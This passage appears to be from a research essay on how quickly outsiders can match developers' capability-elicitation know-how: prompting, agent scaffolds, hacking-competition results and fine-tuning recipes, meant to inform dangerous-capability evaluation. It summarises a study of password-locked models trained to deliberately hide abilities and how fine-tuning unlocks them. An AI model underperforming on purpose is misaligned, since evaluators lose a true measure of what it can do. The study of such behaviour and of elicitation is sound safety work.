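Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other papers, which often tested several changes at once. They also found smaller gains from chain of thought when they repeated the estimate with data on newer models. A gain on one benchmark doesn't make a model equivalent to a larger one, which would usually be better at everything.

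These prices leave out the cost of human labour, which matters most for rediscovery. The price of using a technique is a poor guide to how long it takes to think of it. But once an outsider has the idea, the low prices mean that money is rarely the obstacle. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, to leave a safety buffer for later improvements.

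### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024 METR, an evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, published a study that tried to separate the developer's contribution from the evaluator's. METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers, researching on the web and making rough estimates. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

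After only its main training run, the model solved 5% of the tasks in a very simple scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% in much the same scaffold. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, further training that teaches a model such things as following instructions. This difference was about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then tried to improve on 30% by changing the format of the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a copy of the model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings chose the most promising one. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant, because with 195 tasks chance alone can produce a difference of about nine points between two such scores. The trained copy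 was an imperfect checker of the kind described above, so eight proposals helped far less than eight independent chances to get the step right.

Most of the measured gain therefore came from OpenAI's internal know-how. Outsiders benefited from it without learning it, because OpenAI had built it into the model they were paying to use. Someone with only the raw weights would have had to redo that work. So a result on a released model can be easy to reproduce even if the methods behind it are hard to rediscover.

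The experiment is weaker evidence that evaluators have little left to add. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's share look larger. METR also could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, left out several obvious techniques, and used tasks similar to those OpenAI had probably already optimised for. METR suspected there was more room for improvement on dangerous abilities.

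There was more room for improvement in cybersecurity. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, write that earlier researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40% for GPT-4o on a popular set of hacking exercises. In five weeks, a team at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, raised it to 92%. This gain of 52 percentage points came from work similar to that behind METR's gain of eight. A plausible explanation for the difference is that developers' general training had left more undone in a specialised field.

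### How chain-of-thought prompting spread

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 (Marginal Revolution, 2020) and reported in its paper that the model failed at most simple multiplication problems. By July, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of OpenAI's service and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found a better way to prompt it. When they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step, the model often got it right.

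Several people seem to have found the trick independently. Reynolds and McDonell credit Zachary Robertson, who wrote about guiding GPT-3 through a problem in dialogue, and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who did the same on maths problems in AI Dungeon. On 17 July, Gwern (2020) warned other users that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, and added that nearly all of GPT-3's apparent failures had come from his own prompts and settings. Hobbyists had overturned part of the developer's headline result in about two months.

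The academic papers came later, starting with Reynolds and McDonell's description of the method in February 2021. At the end of that year, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues reported in *Show Your Work* (2021) that letting models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" produced large gains. In January 2022, 18 months after the first discoveries, Wei and colleagues published the paper that gave the technique its usual name and made it widely known.

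Not all of these were strictly rediscoveries. The players and early users swapped tips online, and the later academic groups may have heard about the trick, so nobody can say how many found it entirely by themselves. Wei and colleagues also point out that researchers had been training models to write out intermediate steps since 2017. Still, people found the method several times soon after the release, which suggests that it was easy to find for anyone who spent time with the model.

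Chain-of-thought prompting probably spread slowly for two reasons. Wei and colleagues found that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and made some smaller ones worse. Few researchers could use a model that large in 2020, so those who tried the method on smaller models would have seen no benefit. Knowledge of good prompts was also scattered. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that people mostly shared successful prompts on blogs and social media, and that collecting them all was not feasible.

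Secrecy gave the discoverers almost no lead here, because they posted their method almost at once. Yet people who read the right forums were about a year and a half ahead of those who waited for a well-known paper. A public method can still give its early users an advantage, and anyone worried about misuse should assume that some of those users are not evaluators.

By 2023, developers routinely trained models on such step-by-step reasoning. Users no longer needed to know the trick, which became part of the kind of know-how that METR found in OpenAI's post-training.

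### What open competitions find

Evaluators can also recruit outsiders on purpose, whereas the players of AI Dungeon had no plan to evaluate GPT-3. In March 2025 Palisade Research ran AI tracks in two hacking competitions, in which teams look for hidden strings, and offered $7,500 in bounties. Petrov and Volkov report the results.

The first event lasted 48 hours and had 403 registered teams and 20 challenges. The best AI agent came 20th, in the top 5%, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges. The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, had more than 8,000 teams and 62 harder and more varied challenges. The best AI agent solved 20 and came 859th, roughly the top 10%. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the agents did, because many registered teams never solved anything. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the best agents were in the top 13% at the first event and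 the top 21% at the second.

Palisade had set the difficulty of the first event so that its own older agent would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14 of 20 on the day, and the winner's 19 showed how much it had been missing. The effort behind the top scores varied enormously:

- CAI, the winning agent, came from a startup that had spent about 500 hours developing it.
- An individual who entered as "imperturbable" spent 17 hours, mostly on adjusting prompts for existing tools. The prompts told the model not to guess the hidden string from its likely meaning, to inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and to use particular tools that were easier for it.
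- Palisade's second agent was Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with a prompt for such competitions.

All three solved 19 challenges. They had nearly run out of challenges, so the event can't show how much CAI gained from its other 483 hours. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 5. But about two thirds of those challenges required the agent to connect to another machine, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. An in-house team in Palisade's position that ran only its own agents would have reported 5 out of 62.

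An open competition is much like repeated attempts, but by different teams. Running one scaffold ten times repeats its blind spots, as Palisade's missing connection shows, while ten teams are less likely to all have the same blind spot. Organisers can also tell at once who has succeeded, because they hold the hidden strings. Bounties are therefore good at catching mistaken assumptions and missing tools, which other competent people tend to notice quickly.

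Open competitions are probably worse at bringing out rare and expensive methods. Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies either serve private customers or prove themselves in other ways. CAI's makers entered uninvited. Winning the whole prize pool would have paid them $15 an hour, so they presumably had other reasons to build the agent. An open competition also shows its tasks to every entrant, and evaluators of other dangerous abilities may be unable to allow that.

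### Published evaluations and the newest models

Academic papers are a poor guide to what outsiders can get from AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers, nearly all from 2022 to early 2026, that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or science. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

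Among the 12,668 papers Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. But most papers do not state when the tests took place, so the dates had to be estimated. In the 746 scored papers that do state a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the estimated dates may not explain the whole difference.

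The index measures which model the researchers used, not how well they prompted it. On elicitation, the audit mainly shows that the papers disclose little. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, a built-in form of chain of thought that users can often switch on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models state which setting the researchers used. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular model tested.

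Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. Their sample also covers ordinary professional tasks, and specialists who evaluate dangerous capabilities may well be more up to date. But a developer that used such papers to judge its lead over outsiders would probably overestimate that lead, because an attacker can use the newest public model with reasoning switched on, regardless of what the papers tested.

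## Agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold is the software that makes prompts, tools and repeated attempts into an agent by joining them in a working loop. It can take an evaluator weeks or months to build. The lead it gives the evaluator depends on how much better it is than a scaffold an outsider could build in a few days. Researchers who have compared scaffolds report anything from no measurable difference to almost 50 percentage points.

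### One task through two scaffolds

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. It makes most of these measurements in two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Suppose the task is to repair a web server that won't start. The settings file misspells a folder name, and the server lacks permission to write its log.

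In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. For example, if the task is to get a server running, the scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command to start the server. The scaffold runs the command, records the error message about a missing folder and calls the model again with the whole record. The model opens the settings file, corrects the spelling of the folder's name and tries again, but the server stops with an error about the log. The model grants the permission needed for the log, starts the server successfully and submits its answer. The whole process takes seven calls to the model and seven actions.

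A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to send the record again each time. If the task description and each step are 1,000 tokens long, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 7,000 on the seventh, and 28,000 over all seven. Over n calls it reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, which is about 5 million for 100 calls. On long tasks, the record can also outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. The scaffold then has to drop or summarise something, and the model may lose a detail it needs later.

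Before every action, Triframe asks an advisor, a separate call to the same model, to read the record and suggest a strategy. Several actors then each propose an action, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. After the error about the missing folder, one actor might propose creating the folder, another opening the settings file, and a third reinstalling the server. With one advisor, three actors and two raters, seven steps take 42 calls instead of 7.

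The extra calls help most when a wrong action does lasting damage. Reinstalling the server might wipe its settings, and a model in ReAct would find this out only afterwards. Creating the folder does little harm, because the model can delete it. But the raters have to judge each proposal without seeing its result, so they are imperfect checkers, like the trained copy of GPT-4 that METR used in 2024 to choose among eight proposals.

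The scaffolds that AI companies sell have much in common with these two. METR describes OpenAI's Codex as a loop similar to ReAct with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start helper agents at any point to search the code or plan its next steps. In the server example, a helper could look for every mention of the misspelt folder and return a short report, so the main record would not include the files it read. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also optimised its product for its own models, whereas METR uses ReAct and Triframe for models in general.

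### Comparisons that found large gaps

Much of the evidence for large effects comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of accuracy and cost results for the same models in several scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used it to compare a general-purpose scaffold, HAL Generalist, with mostly benchmark-specific ones. In HAL Generalist, the model takes every action, including web searches, by writing Python code. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, switching to a better scaffold could give the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a fixed level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so they equate such a switch with roughly two years of progress.

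That figure is the most extreme in their data. Their charts also show the lowest price at which each scaffold reached a given accuracy with any model, so part of the saving may come from a better scaffold making a cheaper model good enough. Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, but some needed far more tokens. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

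The largest gaps in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, published in May 2026, come from the same leaderboard's results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench. This benchmark gives an agent a real software project and a description of a fault, then uses hidden tests to check the repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold for this kind of work, and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting also scored 34 points lower in HAL Generalist, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower. On 50 tasks, a 34-point gap is 17 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance.

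The paper also argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparably strong models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the models were selected for similar strength and the scaffolds were not. It shows that the ranking of closely matched models can depend on the scaffold, but not that scaffolds matter more than models in general.

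### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest example of a large gap is on ARC-AGI-3, and its cause was very simple. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no instructions, where an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number that people need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests all models in one minimal scaffold, which leaves each model to keep its own notes.

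OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8%. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the message history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings in its own service, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

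According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores across several levels of reasoning effort of 62.7% in the standard scaffold, costing about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, costing about $19,000. The difference was wider at the lowest level of reasoning effort, where the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%.

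In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an article on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that this result used the adapted setup and that the model scored 70.3% in the standard one. The gap was about 30 points for Astra, compared with about 37 for its predecessor. It would have shrunk anyway as the standard score improved, because the adapted score could not rise above 100%.

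Outsiders could have closed most of this gap just by noticing that the test had left both settings off and turning them on, since both were options in a service that OpenAI sells. Copying the method without OpenAI would be harder, because customers don't see the model's full reasoning and their software has to rely on OpenAI's service to save it. The standard scaffold's notes are meant as a substitute that works with any provider, but they were clearly worse.

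A competition on the same benchmark produced another kind of substitute. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline, without a hosted model. The team and OpenAI may not have faced the same games, so the score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Still, it suggests that outsiders can get quite far with a different approach.

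### Comparisons that found small gaps

In February 2026 METR tested whether the companies' own scaffolds would beat its simpler ones, comparing Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. To check whether any difference could be chance, it used bootstrapping, which resamples the results at random many times and repeats the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Triframe may have been slightly better than Codex, but neither difference was statistically significant.

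METR checked whether the test was unfair to the companies. It read the runs where Claude Code and Codex did much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. The pairing of models with scaffolds slightly favoured METR's scaffolds, since early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

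This may be partly because Claude Code and Codex are built for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck too closely to its to-do list. In one run, it reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that scaffolds make less difference to bug repair as models improve. They started from public results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, and compared other scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. OpenHands, a more complex scaffold, scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points higher with the later Claude 4 Sonnet.

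They then ran ten open-weight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, the coding agent that Vidoc Security had used to look for the Mythos flaws. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular in the DeepSeek family, where OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest.

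In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark's faulty tasks and ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the 642 that remained. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by 7.5. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved around 96% of the tasks, so no scaffold could have raised their scores much.

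### Why the studies disagree

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) points out that other recent studies conflict in the same way. One found differences of up to 44 points between open-source scaffolds for a single small coding model. Another found that accuracy depended mostly on the model, and that the scaffold changed the cost by a factor of up to 2.6. The comparisons below show a similar range.

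| Benchmark | Model | Lower-scoring scaffold | Higher-scoring scaffold | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | standard, 62.7% | OpenAI's settings, 99.9% | 37.2 | ARC Prize |
| SWE-bench, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | HAL Generalist, 12% | SWE-agent, 46% | 34 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, 52.8% | OpenHands, 66.4% | 13.6 | Hu and colleagues |
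| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 4 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, 64.9% | OpenHands, 70.4% | 5.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| ProgramBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mini-SWE-agent, 45.1% | Claude Code, 52.8% | 7.6 | Hu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro, 300 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mini-SWE-agent, 33.7% | OpenCode, 34.3% | 0.6 | Hu and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | Pi, 96.0% | OpenCode, 97.7% | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |

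Weak baselines account for the two largest gaps in the table. In each, the lower score comes from a scaffold that hindered the model, by discarding its reasoning or by making it do everything through Python. Gundlach and colleagues concede that their results depend on using HAL Generalist as the baseline, and that many scaffolds would look far better still against a baseline without tools. METR compared only reasonably good scaffolds, and the difference disappeared.

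A complex scaffold can be weaker than a simple one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Whether a scaffold is weak also depends on the model inside it. Wang and Huang tested models with at most 4.7 billion parameters, small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files. This happened in 69% of runs in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 6% in Mingbird, a scaffold they wrote for small models. Yet Kimi K3, a far stronger model, solved 97.5% of the repair tasks in mini-SWE-agent.

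Starace's 28-point gap on GAIA is for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, and it excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct baseline also had different tools from the two more structured scaffolds, so the design of the loop may not explain the whole gap.

Model strength explains some of the disagreement, but its effect doesn't always go in the same direction. Gains measured in points have to shrink as scores approach 100%, so the share of remaining failures that a scaffold removes is a fairer measure. OpenHands removed 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 16% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Another entry on the same leaderboard, listed as "Tools", removed 22% and 21% with the same two models, and 17% with the stronger Claude 4 Opus.

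On other tasks, stronger models gain more from a complex scaffold. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode on ProgramBench, in which the agent writes a whole program from scratch to match the behaviour of an existing one. In Starace's experiment, Opus 4.7 gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. GPT-5.5, another leading model, hardly gained at all.

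How much a scaffold helps probably depends more on the kind of task than on the strength of the model. In the table, a product-grade scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 0.6 points on bug repair and by 7.6 points on writing whole programs, although the two tasks used different products. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and that developers may have trained models specifically on it. If so, the models have already learned what the scaffold would otherwise supply.

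Summarising old material is a standard component that can help on one task and hurt on another. It was one of the two settings that raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. On ProgramBench, compressing the agent's record lowered the score by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later.

A scaffold can suit particular models as well as particular tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this by splitting the variation in scores on 22 benchmarks into its sources. If a benchmark had unlimited tasks, the reliability of its ranking of models would be

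σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(MA)/n)

where σ²(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²(MA) is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds in the test. If the two variances are equal, testing in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5, and testing in four gives 0.8. Adding tasks cannot make up for having too few scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99). The reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. An outsider who borrows a scaffold may therefore not get its reported gain with a different model.

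The last cause is that some studies measure accuracy and others measure cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with nearly the same accuracy. The hundredfold difference that Gundlach and colleagues report is also a difference in cost. Someone with enough money can ignore a factor of two, but a larger factor can become a difference in ability when answers are easy to check, because a scaffold that costs a tenth as much allows ten attempts for the same money.

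### What outsiders can match quickly

If weak baselines cause the largest gaps, a good scaffold helps mostly by avoiding mistakes, and outsiders can do that with widely known parts. Hu and colleagues tested this fairly directly. They wrote minimal versions of five components from the general design of products such as Claude Code and Codex, and added them to mini-SWE-agent. The components were tools for reading and editing files, compression of the record, a to-do list, helper agents, and written guides that the model can open when needed.

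On ProgramBench, NanoHarness, a research scaffold with five simple components, scored 7.4 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 more with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code's gains were 9.5 and 7.6 points, so NanoHarness recovered about four fifths of them. This wasn't quite rediscovery, because the team knew what the commercial products contained, but almost any outsider who builds a scaffold today knows this too. The ideas alone were enough to recover most of the gains.

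The generic know-how therefore includes the basic loop, a command line, file tools, a record that keeps the model's reasoning, a to-do list, and a check before the agent submits. A competent engineer who knows this list could probably match an evaluator's general-purpose scaffold within weeks. For comparison, Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its work on time horizons. AI systems have also begun to design scaffolds, which could shorten the work further.

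Much of the remaining effort goes into fixing installation and compatibility problems. Two of the three scaffolds in the study by Dan and colleagues wouldn't install on some of the test machines until the team patched them. Those two also led agents to use a different version of a standard program from the one the scoring software used, and 13 runs were lost as a result. Outsiders have to find and fix such problems themselves, but each one takes hours or days, and a clear error message often reveals it.

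Task-specific know-how takes longer to rediscover. The component that helped most on ProgramBench was a set of helper agents written for that benchmark. One studied how the original program behaved, another compared its output with the new program's, and a third reviewed the work before submission. These agents raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4.5. General software engineering helpers, with roles such as design and testing, lowered the scores.

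Hu and colleagues also read failed runs by hand and found that agents tended to test the original program either far too much or far too little. In one case, mini-SWE-agent ran 133 tests and its program passed 25% of the benchmark's checks, while NanoHarness ran 43 and its program passed 68%. In another, mini-SWE-agent ran only 3 tests and NanoHarness ran 45, and the result rose from 62% to 75%. Anyone can copy the remedy after reading about it, but discovering it takes similar tasks, many failed runs, and people who can tell why the runs failed.

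Scaffold know-how is thus hardest to match in specialised fields, where outsiders have few tasks to practise on and developers have done little training. A secret scaffold is most likely to give a real lead in these fields. However, most of the comparisons here use software engineering, which has many public tasks, so they provide little evidence of how long such a lead would last in a field without them.

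### Models trained inside their own scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues set out an argument that outsiders may still be unable to match a company that develops a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so that the model gets used to the scaffold's tools and formats. It can also adjust Claude Code to suit the strengths of the model, whose internals only Anthropic can inspect. Each would then improve the other. Outsiders could copy Claude Code's scaffold after it leaked in March, but they would still lack a model trained in it, and training one from scratch would cost far too much.

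This would repeat what happened to chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a trick that users had to know and became part of the models' training. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in agents. Developers increasingly train models to do the planning, tool use and error recovery that scaffolds used to handle, and they have started to update the model and the scaffold together. Know-how in a model's weights is much harder to copy than software.

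OpenAI provides the best-documented example of a match between training and scaffold. It says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long. The models' scores fell sharply when the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did neither. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* also describes an accompanying update to Codex. The new model in the updated Codex completes computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous model did in the old Codex.

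Other evidence is easier to explain without joint training. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and Grok 4 scored 72–75% on SWE-bench Verified in xAI's own scaffold, compared with 58.6% in SWE-agent. Anthropic and xAI may have written good scaffolds that would have helped any model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show that Anthropic already benefits from developing its models and scaffold together.

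Researchers could separate the explanations by swapping models and scaffolds between two developers. Let S(a, A) be the score of developer A's model in A's scaffold, S(a, B) the score of the same model in B's scaffold, and so on. The advantage of the matched pairs is

J = [S(a, A) − S(a, B)] − [S(b, A) − S(b, B)]

If A's scaffold improves every model by the same amount, J is zero. If Claude gains 8 points when it moves from Codex to Claude Code, and a GPT model gains 3 from the same move, J is 5, and only those 5 points need a special explanation. Even they might come from a company tuning the scaffold to the finished model, which an outsider with ordinary access could also do by trial and error.

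Hu and colleagues ran part of this test. On ProgramBench, Claude Code beat OpenCode by 0.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 0.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code therefore works well with other companies' models, and its general design is only slightly better than an open-source rival's. They didn't test Claude, so their results don't show whether it would have gained more from Claude Code.

METR's comparison is the most direct evidence against a large advantage, because Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a scaffold that METR hadn't tuned to it. The GPT-5 half of the comparison is weaker evidence because, to keep things simple, METR tested plain GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for coding in Codex. METR considers it plausible that GPT-5-Codex is much better at using Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon, though an increase just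 short of a doubling would still be large.

Third-party scaffolds don't seem to fall behind immediately either. OpenAI's launch-day announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes the makers of Devin, a coding agent with its own scaffold, who report state-of-the-art results on their internal benchmark. This is weak evidence, since it is a customer's praise and the benchmark is private, but it at least shows that an outside company could use the new model without a long adjustment.

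If training a model and its scaffold together turns out to matter, the effect on secrecy will depend on the outsider. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a thief would need both the model's weights and its scaffold to get the full performance. A rival company would have to train its own model. But anyone who pays for Claude Code or Codex gets the matched model and scaffold, with the provider's safeguards in place, and doesn't have to rediscover how the company made them.

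## Fine-tuning recipes

An outsider who wants to train a model for a new task needs a fine-tuning recipe, meaning the data, training method and settings. A recipe that draws out an ability the model already has is usually easy to rediscover, and a few correct examples are often enough. A recipe that teaches the model a new ability is much harder to find, mainly because good training material is scarce.

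### How fine-tuning works

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, and uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the wanted output becomes more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples, each with a prompt and a good answer. For every token of the answer, the software computes a loss

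L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. At a probability of 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 50% it is 0.69. The software then calculates how the loss would change if each weight w moved slightly, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, one of the settings in the recipe. The software repeats this for every example, often many times.

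In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a scorer marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This requires a person or program that can recognise success, but unlike supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't require someone who can do the task to provide good answers for the model to copy.

Reinforcement learning fails if the model never succeeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used a common version called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, there is nothing to compare and the weights do not change. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

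1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 50%, about 8% when p is 1%, and zero when the model cannot do the task at all.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people use a low-rank method called LoRA. It freezes a table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce a Thinking Machines Lab result in which a well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. The basic techniques are public, so any lead that depends on secrecy has to come from the rest of the recipe.

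### Drawing out an ability the model already has

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) offers an informal test, under which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. Fine-tuning elicits an ability if such a prompt exists but the evaluators haven't found it, and teaches the ability if no such prompt exists. Real training often does both, as OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 probably did.

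Few natural examples of hidden abilities are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Testing with the password proved that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, training repeatedly on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one area of maths unlocked the others, usually even when each area had its own password.

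If fine-tuning on one solved programming problem makes a model better at solving others, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability, because one solution cannot contain the knowledge needed to solve thousands of other problems.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than that model but well short of its own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

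Reinforcement learning with a scorer and no good demonstrations recovered most of the locked model's ability to write programs and explain mistakes in code. It did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the imitation almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

The researchers' models were probably easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability would be, possibly because in most cases they had trained the ability shortly before hiding it. In a small-scale experiment, models that had hidden the ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount.

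### Is fine-tuning the only way in?

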